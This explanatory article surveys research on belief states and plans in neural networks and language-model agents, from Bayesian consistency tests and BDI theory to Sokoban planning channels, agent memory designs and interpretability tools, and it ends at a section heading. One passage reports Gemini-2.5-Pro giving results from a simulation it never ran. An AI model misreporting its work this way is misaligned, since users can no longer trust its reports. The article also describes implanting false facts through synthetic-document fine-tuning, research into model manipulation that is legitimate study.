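A model can have the right information and still weigh it badly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether language models' probabilities fit together. They might measure how probable a model considers it that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. They also measure how probable the model makes that remark for a fan of each author. Bayes' rule requires that

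log(odds after) − log(odds before) = log(Pr(remark | Austen) / Pr(remark | Shakespeare))

Across models from five families, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. But every model changed its odds too little. The largest, with nearly 15 billion parameters, had a slope of 0.48, so when its own probabilities implied a tenfold change in the odds, it typically changed them about threefold. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but suspect it is related to the remarks being much less probable than the authors' names. They also caution that the probability of a phrase may be a poor measure of the belief a model acts on.

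Another test, which *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) attributes to Falck and colleagues (2024), needs no outside evidence. Suppose a model is given a series of coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.6. If the model then generates more tosses itself, they provide no new information about the coin. The probability may change during any single run, but its average over many runs should stay at 0.6. The language models that Falck and colleagues tested did not meet this condition.

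More recent results depend heavily on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes and told models how probable each experimental result was for each class. The models then had to work out the probability of each class from a series of results. Without written reasoning, all five models tested gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal observer did after the full series.

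When they wrote out their reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly proposed a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal observer.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' forecasts contradicted one another. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule of this kind in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models know the rules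 of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next.

### How both sides can be right

Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask how much of the world a network needs to represent. The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues also covers networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they trained one of these networks further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it was originally trained on. A probe could therefore find much of the board in such a network while a stricter test found errors in it, and both results could be correct.

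The studies also measure different things. Sarfati and colleagues found representations of a current condition, while most of the failures that Vafa and colleagues report concern the rules by which conditions change. Evidence that a model represents one correctly isn't evidence that it represents the other correctly. The taxi transformers' activations, for example, appeared to encode the current location correctly even though the map of which streets connect was incoherent.

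Written reasoning explains another part of the conflict. Filbry and colleagues gave their models the full rules and let them write out their calculations, so every intermediate result became part of the context. Success in this setting shows that a model can compute a belief distribution when asked, but not that its activations contain one whenever it reads. Failures without written reasoning are also inconclusive, because a model might represent the evidence but be unable to turn it into accurate percentages in one step.

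A model can also give consistent answers without holding a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has a model secretly choose an item and answer yes/no questions about it. The model's internal target can drift from one item to another without its answers ever contradicting each other, so a consistent transcript doesn't prove that the model kept the same target throughout.

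Finally, a belief that a probe can read may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models with an ideal Bayesian assistant. The researchers decoded both beliefs and choices of action from the models' hidden activations. The models behaved more like the ideal assistant where their decoded choices were closer to its choices, but not significantly more where their decoded beliefs were closer to its beliefs. The researchers conclude that their probes can't establish whether the beliefs affect the models' predictions.

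## Does the belief state contain the agent's plans?

An agent's belief state may include intentions, which are steps or plans the agent has chosen and keeps until it completes or drops them. The reason for storing them isn't obvious, because an agent that knows enough to choose a plan now could choose again at every step, using newer information.

### Why settle on a plan in advance?

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that shape what an agent thinks about next. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons for having such plans. Deliberation takes time, and an agent may have little of it when it must act. Agents also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

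In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention gives him a definite problem, how to get to the airport, and combines with his other plans to rule out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he only has to compare a taxi with a bus. His intention also lets his spouse plan to meet him when he lands.

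Such plans usually leave many details undecided. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), someone plans to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay. Her plan is compatible with a plan to spend all her cash at lunch, but it wouldn't be if she had already decided to pay for the book in cash. Her plans also affect her beliefs. Once she intends to go to a meeting, she can normally assume she will be there and base other decisions on that.

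Intentions would be little use for any of this if the agent kept reconsidering them. Suppose the office robot needs 5 seconds to plan a route and 1 second to travel each metre. A 60-metre trip takes 65 seconds if the robot plans once, and 360 seconds if it plans again at every metre. Suppose someone then opens a door along the way, creating a shortcut that would save 3 seconds. If the robot stopped to replan, it would be right to switch to the shortcut, but it would arrive 2 seconds later than if it had kept to its original route without replanning. Bratman concludes that an agent can reasonably act on an intention that it would reasonably have abandoned if it had reconsidered.

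The robot can't know exactly what replanning would save until it has replanned, so it needs a quick rule for when to try. In Bratman and colleagues' design, a "filter" discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an "override" lets some through if they meet conditions set in advance, such as a threat or an unusually good opportunity. According to Bratman, people rely on habits for the same purpose, and a habit can be reasonable even if it sometimes makes them miss a shortcut.

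Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Thompson holds that to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however little one has done. If he is right, it might be a mistake to look for intentions in an agent's memory. But his view doesn't easily explain how a person can still intend to walk home by the shortest route after a wrong turn has made that impossible. Most philosophers of action treat intentions as mental states, and designers who build agents with intentions usually store them explicitly.

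### The belief-desire-intention loop

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a design with three separate stores. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are objectives that may conflict with one another, and intentions are the courses of action it has chosen. All three belong to the belief state in the broad sense. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It reads a queue of recent events and generates options.
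2. It deliberates, selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it performs that action.
4. It adds any new external events to the queue.
5. It drops the desires it has achieved and the intentions it has carried out.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that have become impossible.

Proving what follows from a full set of beliefs could take unlimited time, so the practical version of the agent stores only simple facts about the present, without "either/or" statements or probabilities. It has explicit intentions but no belief distribution.

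Designers also have to decide what should make the agent give up an intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define an agent's commitment to its goals by the conditions under which it can drop them. Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies. A "single-minded" agent lets its beliefs change and drops intentions accordingly, while an "open-minded" agent also drops them when its desires change. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions, so its beliefs are an unreliable record of what its sensors have picked up.

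Rao and Georgeff applied the design to air traffic at Sydney airport, where their system was on trial with live radar data. One of its agents works out the best landing order and commits to it single-mindedly. It keeps the order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one can't arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still arrive on time, the agent does nothing, whereas under classical decision theory it would recalculate the whole sequence.

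How committed an agent should be to its plans depends on how fast its world changes. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge describes experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, with "cautious" ones, which did so constantly. Bold agents did better in environments that changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents tended to do better in fast-changing environments, since they noticed when a plan would fail or a new opportunity appeared.

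### The case against storing plans

In a POMDP, the belief distribution determines the value of every plan, and therefore the best next action. An agent with an optimal policy can look up that action without remembering what it intended a moment ago. For example, an agent that has heard one growl from the left doesn't need to store a plan to open the right-hand door after one more. If the second growl comes, the updated probability of 0.97 is enough to select the door. A stored plan is then at most a convenience, and Bratman and colleagues allow that an agent with unlimited computing power might choose afresh at every instant.

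A stored plan can even replace the belief distribution, as the plan graph does in the tiger problem.

The argument against storing plans assumes that the agent already has the policy, or can work out the best action without using time or computation. For two doors, a designer can calculate the policy in advance. When there are too many possible situations for that, the agent has to plan as it goes, and if it discards a plan, it may have to work it out again.

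Coordination is a subtler case. Suppose the robot has told Ana that it will bring her parcel to the north entrance, although the south entrance would have been equally good. If it forgets this and chooses again, it may well go to the wrong entrance. The classical argument still holds if the environment state includes what Ana expects, because the robot can then believe that she is waiting at the north entrance and go there for that reason. But to believe this, the robot must have kept some information about what it told her, so it is storing a belief with much the same content as the intention.

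### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence that neural networks store plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks studied are recurrent and follow a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. Their three layers run three times per move, and each pass through the layers is called a tick. Researchers trained the networks by reward alone, without giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

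Sokoban also helps separate plans from beliefs about the world. The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance, so the agent has no hidden state to track, and with unlimited computation it could choose its moves without memory. But the network can do only limited computation before each move, so it may benefit from remembering unfinished plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the activations at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow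 was missing.

These paths formed over several ticks. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the agent first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the network was still developing its plan.

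The researchers tested whether the plans affected behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they altered the agent's own planned path, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Altering a box's planned path worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Changing the activations by a similar amount in random directions worked at most about a third of the time on average.

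In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of the same design and ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. However, good predictions did not guarantee a large effect on behaviour. The F1 score below measures prediction, and a perfect probe would score 100.

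| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | How often changing it changed the action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86 | 49% |
| Agent's own next direction from each square | 72 | 7% |
| Next box | 74 | 6% |
| Next target | 54 | 5% |

The 49% probably underestimates how much the box plan matters, because the agent often resisted changes that would have trapped a box. When the researchers counted a success if any alternative direction worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The corresponding figure for the agent's own direction was 21%.

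Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found a simpler representation in the same network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square. Many of these channels stand for a direction, so a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers read and changed the channels directly, they controlled the agent's own movements 53% of the time, compared with 21% using the probe. They attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

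They then tested whether the network relied on plans it had stored earlier. They erased what 59 plan-related channels had carried over from previous steps, but let the network recompute what it could from a single observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan-related channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

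The plans form through connections between channels. Some connections start a path next to a box or target, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other, and soon only the one with slightly higher values is active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. These later results show that the network holds competing routes and selects between them, though more crudely than a textbook search algorithm does. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported in 2024, with low confidence, that it did not seem to compare several plans before choosing one.

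The network can also store a step for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's direction before the first box has moved. Once the first box has gone, that direction passes to a short-term channel, which can affect the next move.

Training even led the agent to give itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began such a circle and improved faster than usual while it walked. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

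### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may represent a word long before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that by the end of this line, the model already represented possible rhymes for the next, such as "rabbit".

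*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions and back. The description of the activation at the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Without intervention, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the model represented the line's last word seven words ahead.

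The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them, at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "a ferocious mouse". Because the researchers steered only at the line break, the information must have passed from there to the end of the next line, which attention allows.

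The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or not survive the conversion intact. The edit also changed the carrots to cheese, so part of the effect may come from the change of subject. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering overrode the rhyme instead of leading the model to another word that rhymes.

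A couplet is a good place to look for planning because the rhyme restricts the last word and leaves the rest of the line fairly free. Ordinary prose rarely restricts a later word that tightly, so planning seven words ahead in a poem is weak evidence about how far ahead a model plans when it writes a report or a computer program.

### Prediction and commitment

If someone can predict an agent's action by reading its activations, the activations may encode a plan or just a belief that leads to the action. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented the other language well before writing any of it, so someone reading its activations could have predicted the switch. But in the Russian case, descriptions of the activations suggest that the model had become fixated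 on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model may have answered in Russian because of this mistaken belief, without having decided earlier to do so.

Changing the activations shows whether they affect the action, but this doesn't always separate a plan from a belief either. The one-bit agent in the T-maze stores "left" and later turns left, and switching the bit makes it turn right. The bit could equally well be a belief that the reward is on the left or an intention to go there. To tell them apart, one could give the agent a new goal halfway along the corridor, such as avoiding the side with the reward. A belief about the reward should stay the same, while an intention to turn left should change. This test doesn't work on an agent whose goals can't change, and for such an agent the distinction may make no practical difference.

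This ambiguity is less of a problem in Sokoban, because the board is fully visible and the channels represent future moves. Experiments show that the network's plans predict its moves and help cause them. The erasure test also shows that the network relies on plans carried over from earlier steps. The channels that hold a second box's direction until the first box has passed behave much like intentions.

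Commitment in Bratman's sense also requires some resistance to reconsidering, so a committed agent will sometimes carry out a plan that it would have dropped if it had thought again. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this. They forced the network to follow a worse plan for a while, then stopped interfering. In most cases the network formed a better plan and followed it. They could make it stick to one option only when two were equally good.

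This suggests that the agent is closer to Wooldridge's cautious type than to the bold one. The test was imperfect, though, because the researchers changed the plan only at the square the agent or box was on. The rest of the original plan was still in memory and may have led the agent to return to it. The network also gains little by sticking to a plan, because it runs the same nine layers of computation before every move whether or not it changes its plan. Revising a plan therefore takes it no extra time, whereas replanning takes the office robot 5 seconds.

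The rhyme experiments show that a representation at the line break can influence a later word, which is evidence of a plan that has some effect on the output. They don't test whether the model would still end the line with "rabbit" if the words in between made another rhyme fit better. A model that chose its ending again at every token, giving some weight to its earlier choice, could produce the same results.

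## How do language-model agents keep their beliefs up to date?

A language model keeps nothing between runs except its weights, so an agent built on one needs somewhere to store what it learns as it works. Usually, a program adds each action and observation to the context as text, and the model reads the whole record before choosing the next action. In a common design called ReAct, the model also writes brief reasoning before each action.

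### Four places to hold information

The information behind an agent's action can come from four places.

| Place | How it changes | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | through further training | people with a copy of the model, though they can't read facts off the numbers |
| Context | the agent adds text; a program may cut or summarize it | anyone with the logs |
| External memory (notes or records stored outside the model) | the agent or a program writes, edits and deletes entries | anyone with access to the store |
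| Activations | the model computes them from its weights and context | people who can run the model and record its internal state |

Suppose an agent is arranging a Saturday meeting. Its weights contain the general knowledge that most offices are empty at weekends. Its external memory contains a note that Ana works on Saturdays, and its context contains a message that Ana is ill this week. The conclusion that nobody will be in the office may exist only in the agent's activations until the agent writes it down.

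The weights affect how the agent interprets everything else, but they are not normally part of the belief state. External memory affects the agent only when a program copies an entry into the context. The activations add no evidence, because a program can recompute them from the weights and the context. If someone deletes a message from the context and no copy exists elsewhere, the agent loses it.

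### Learned knowledge against new evidence

The context may contradict what a model learned in training. Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as a Bayesian update. Training gives the model prior odds on behaving in a certain way, and each example in the context adds evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two models of similar size, the probability of the new behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, which corresponds to

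log(odds after *N* examples) = log(prior odds) + *c* × *N*^(1 − *α*)

If the examples were independent, Bayes' rule would make the evidence grow in proportion to *N*. If *α* is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and 100 examples bring the odds to even. The probability is 3% after 25 examples and 95% after 200. Someone who stopped testing at 25 might conclude that the examples had almost no effect.

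Steering the activations raised or lowered the number of examples the model needed to change its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues explain this as a direct change to the model's belief. Their formula also predicted the results for steering strengths they had not used to fit it.

An agent's beliefs can also change when nobody is trying to change them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) measures a model's beliefs by what it answers when asked and by which actions it takes through a software tool, and compares both with its behavior in an empty context. The added context may be an argument from another agent meant to persuade the model, or just material the model has read while doing research.

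Such a shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that reads good evidence should change its answers. But an agent's task may lead it to read one-sided evidence. An operator who tested the model only in an empty context would not know what it believes after working for a day.

Developers can also change a belief by training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume some false fact, and the developers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues checked whether models recognize these documents as artificial. Before this training, a Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning that they were. It still adopted the false facts when trained on the documents, and afterwards it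 rated documents on those topics as more realistic.

An ideal observer would discount evidence from a source it considered fake. Training a language model doesn't do this automatically, because it adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, even if the model would classify the source as fake when prompted.

Arguing against an implanted fact tests how deeply a model holds it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares three ways to implant a fact: stating it in the prompt, training the model on 10,000 documents about it, and training the model on a few hundred documents for each of many facts. In the third method, a tag before each document states the relevant fact, so the model learns to treat whatever is in the tag as true. This method worked better than an ordinary prompt. A fact in the prompt is also easier to inspect than one trained into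 the weights, but the model gave it up more easily over several rounds of push-back.

### When an agent ignores what it sees

An agent looking for a knife may see one on a table and then decide it still needs to find one. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in ALFWorld, a simulated house where agents read descriptions of rooms and type commands. The paper reports that this is the predominant failure in unsuccessful runs. It affects agents that rely on prompts alone as well as agents trained on examples or by reward.

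The researchers collected 100 such cases from trained agents. In each, they asked the model a yes/no question about the fact it had overlooked, such as whether there was a knife on the table. They measured its belief as

(score for "yes" − score for "no", given the history) − (the same difference without the history)

The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. Before the agent's last action, its belief was close to neutral. After choosing the action but before seeing the result, it had a strong, incorrect expectation. The observation then moved the belief towards the truth, but not far enough to make it correct. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

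In filtering terms, the agent's prediction is too confident and its correction too weak. If an agent is 98% sure that there is no knife, an observation has to be 49 times as probable with a knife as without one to bring the odds to even. A line of text listing a knife on the table should easily be strong enough. The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the probing shows what goes wrong in those cases but not how often they occur.

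When the researchers added a correct description of the environment to the context, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The agents could therefore use the information once it was part of their beliefs. However, the description may also have included information that was missing from the observation.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. The agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the observation, and writes a new summary of its surroundings that replaces the history. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, this raised the success rate from 70.8% to 79.1% for a small Qwen model trained by reward, and from 47.6% to 49.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only new prompts. Across three benchmarks, trained agents gained an average of 10.4 percentage points and prompted agents gained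 3.3.

More reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times before acting, it wrote more but succeeded in only 46.3% of tasks. They think that stating an expectation first makes a mismatch easier to notice. But according to their formulas, the model already has the new observation in its prompt when it writes the expectation, so the expectation isn't a true prediction.

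### Acting on a summary alone

Other designs replace the history mainly because it grows too long. In the design that Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) present in *ABBEL*, a short text is all the agent keeps. The program runs the model twice at each step:

new belief = model(instructions, old belief, last action, new observation)

action = model(instructions, new belief)

These are Poole and Mackworth's *remember* and *command* functions, both carried out by the same language model.

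The researchers tested three leading 2025 models on six tasks, including the word game Wordle, a murder mystery and a customer-service problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with summaries as with the full history on most tasks, and sometimes better. In the murder mystery, the full history seemed to make it keep collecting clues until it ran out of steps without accusing anyone. Two DeepSeek models usually did worse with summaries, especially when observations were long and it was hard to tell which details would matter.

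Some errors persisted because the evidence against them was gone. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, a model might wrongly assume that the code couldn't contain the same digit twice, write a false conclusion into its summary, and rely on it in later steps. Models also produced memories of events that had not happened. They could correct themselves if a later observation contradicted the summary, but they sometimes lost the game because of the wasted guesses.

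Another error came from answers that didn't give the information the model had asked for. If a customer replied "I'm not sure", the model might leave its summary unchanged and then ask the same question again. The summary left out an important hidden variable, which was whether the customer knew the answer. An ideal agent in a POMDP would also repeat its action if its belief distribution had not changed, but its distribution would include this variable, so "I'm not sure" would change it.

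Training improved the summaries. Lidayan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer two questions at a time by searching a collection of documents, then tested it on 16 at a time. With summaries, it answered 3.57 correctly on average, compared with 3.06 for a model trained with the full history, and its longest input and output was about 1,000 tokens instead of 9,600. The model with the full history did slightly better on two questions. The full history also led to better results on a programming task that required asking a user what the code should do. The agent with the full history solved 39% of the problems, compared with 33% for the agent with summaries, though the summaries halved the memory needed.

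In the programming task, the researchers also tried rewarding the model for summaries that made the latest observation easier to reconstruct. This sped up learning at first, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

### Recording progress and failed attempts

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) deals with repeated actions by keeping a list of what the agent has tried. The agent's belief state contains the user's request, the current stage of the task (such as "find the milk"), the actions tried in this stage, the actions now available, and any observations the agent has chosen to save. At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, estimates which stage it has reached, and chooses an action. If the stage hasn't changed, the program adds the last action to the list. Jiang and colleagues note that this belief state is not a probability distribution.

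In tests on eight of the environments in AgentGym, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks. ATLAS, the best earlier system, completed 65.4%, although it did better than PABU in two of the eight. Both systems learned from the same recorded runs but used them differently, and a further experiment on ALFWorld shows how much that difference matters.

| What the model reads | Actions it learns to imitate | Tasks completed |
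|---|---|---|
| Full history | all actions in successful runs | 48.5% |
| Full history | only those that advance the task | 80.5% |
| Full history | all, with unhelpful ones replaced by helpful ones | 84.5% |
| PABU's belief state | all, with unhelpful ones replaced by helpful ones | 90.0% |

Better training examples account for 36 of the 41.5 percentage points gained. The belief state accounts for the other 5.5, and it also halved the amount of text the model had to read.

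### Writing down uncertainty

PABU's agent can record that it has looked in the cupboard, but it has no set way to record that the milk is probably in the fridge. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) writes the belief state as a list of separate claims, each labelled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One model updates the list using the goal, the old list and the new observation. A second model chooses an action using the goal, the updated list and the same observation. The researchers train the two models together, rewarding the second for completing the task and the first mainly for claims that are accurate, consistent and varied in their labels.

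The researchers trained Agent-BRACE on one kind of text adventure and tested it on three. With Qwen3-4B, it completed 79.3% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained by reward to act directly on the full history. But the full-history agent did better in a cooking game, 75.5% to 69.0%, and Agent-BRACE led only slightly on ALFWorld, 30.7% to 27.9%.

The range of labels seems to matter. When the belief model could use only "confirmed" and "unknown", the average across the three games fell to 65.3%. With a plain summary and no labels it was 45.3%, but in that test the researchers also stopped training the belief model. Stopping the training but keeping the labels gave an average of 56.7%, so removing the labels explains only part of the drop to 45.3%.

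The labels are poor probability estimates. Singh and colleagues converted each label to a number and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. An agent that gave every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25, though the paper describes its result as better than chance. The conversion may partly explain the poor scores, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of 0, which gives a true claim labelled "unknown" the worst possible score.

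Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, record uncertainty in external memory. They are concerned about an agent that tries to use an online service, gets no response, and stores the note "service failed". The agent then avoids the service and never finds out that it was only busy. Their system stores several possible explanations, each with its own score. When an observation supports an explanation, the update is

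new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.7 to 0.85. Scores can't exceed 0.99, and one observation in favour of a rival explanation lowers a score to 0.25. With GPT-4o-mini answering questions about long conversations, Belief Memory scored 42.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, slightly above the 41.0 reported for Mem0, an established system. On ALFWorld, it completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best alternative tested.

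Liao and colleagues caution that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The formula treats every observation as independent, so five more failed requests during a single outage can raise a score from 0.7 to the maximum. The scores for competing explanations also don't have to add up to 1, so "permanently broken" and "temporarily busy" can both reach 0.99. This keeps both explanations under consideration but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

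In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), Chattopadhayay and Halder use an ordinary program to update the belief distribution by filtering with the exact rules of the environment. At each step, GPT-4o receives only the resulting probabilities and a fixed task description, and chooses an action.

They tried this on the tiger problem, starting with one growl already heard. With the exact probabilities, the model opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games (95%). It did so in 32 of 40 (80%) both when it saw only the latest observation and when it kept its own belief in words, and in both cases it opened a door at once. With the exact probabilities, it listened another 1.45 times on average, close to the 1.7 that the best policy would need. But in a separate run with the same settings, the model with the exact probabilities opened the safe door in only 21 of 25 games (84%), so the true advantage of having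 them may be smaller.

The second test was a simulated attack on a network of six computers, each either vulnerable or protected. The average reward was −2.8 with exact probabilities and 7.9 with a belief in words, but the uncertainty was too large to show that either was better. The hidden state didn't change between observations, so the test didn't show whether filtering helps an agent keep up with a changing world. The program also has to be given the environment's rules, which nobody can write down for most of the tasks people give to language-model agents.

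### Hypotheses stored as vectors

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, don't write the belief state in words. Their agent keeps one shared vector for what it has observed and eight more for competing hypotheses, such as different places where a laptop might be. Each hypothesis has a weight. After an action, the system checks how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome:

evidence for hypothesis *i* = log Pr(outcome | *i*) − average of this over all eight

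A trained network uses this evidence to update the hypothesis vectors, then recomputes the weights. The method resembles a particle filter with eight particles, except that the network learns how to move and weight them. The language model receives the result as 12 vectors alongside the current observation.

LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5% for PABU. On ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated experiments, LAMB scored 83.5% and PABU 61.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the full history but no training on these tasks, beat both on ALFWorld with 97.5% but fell between them on ScienceWorld with 72.5%.

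Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Ding and colleagues also ran Belief Memory on ALFWorld, where it completed only 6% of the tasks. That is about a tenth of the rate Liao and colleagues reported with a different model and a limit of 50 actions.

ALFWorld may also require less memory than its frequent use in this research suggests. With a limit of 50 actions, LAMB completed 95.5% of the tasks, and 90.5% without the hypothesis vectors. With no belief vectors at all, the language model received only its goal, the current observation, the available actions and its last action, yet it still completed 82%.

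### What a short text leaves out

Ding and colleagues tested how well each kind of memory retains an observation. They trained a linear probe to identify, from an agent's memory eight steps after it visited a place, which of four options it had seen there. The probe was right 98% of the time for LAMB's shared vector, 42% for a full text history and 25%, no better than guessing, for PABU's belief state. The scores for text are low partly because the researchers first averaged each text into a single vector, which lost information. The full history itself contains the observation word for word.

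The agents' behaviour is better evidence that text can leave out something important. On ALFWorld, about 20% of PABU's actions repeated actions that had already failed, even though it keeps a list of what it has tried. LAMB never repeated a failed action. Ding and colleagues suggest that text memories often record that the agent did something but not whether it worked or why it failed.

A summary also reflects what seemed important when the agent wrote it. If an agent looking for milk doesn't record that it saw a knife, it has to search again when the user later asks for one. One solution, suggested by Lidayan and colleagues, is for the agent to act on the summary but keep the complete log in external memory, where it can look things up. The log also lets people check the summary against what the agent observed.

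An agent that stores its memory as vectors doesn't have to write it out at every step, but people can't read vectors directly. LAMB also used the simulator's record of the true state to learn its vectors, and such a record is rarely available for work on real websites or in real offices.

A readable belief state may not explain an agent's action. If the history stays in the context beside the written belief, the model can act on something in the history that the belief leaves out. ABBEL prevents this by having the model choose each action from only the instructions and the written belief. But the model's training still affects how it interprets that belief. For example, a model that assumes codes never repeat a digit may rule out the correct code, even if its written belief contains only true statements and never mentions the assumption.

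## How can people read an agent's belief state?

An agent's written notes may leave out information that affects what it does, so people also try to read its activations. Methods differ in whether someone has to choose a question and whether the method needs the activations or only the agent's text.

| Method | When someone must choose a question | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
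| Linear probe | before fitting the probe | activations | one quantity or category |
| Activation oracle | when using it | activations | an answer in words |
| Jacobian lens | never | activations | a ranked list of words |
| Natural language autoencoder | never | activations | a short description |
| Asking the agent | when asking | text | an answer in words |
| Reading written reasoning | never | text | the agent's own working |

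Outsiders can record the activations of open-weight models, but for most commercial models only the developer can.

### Probes and steering

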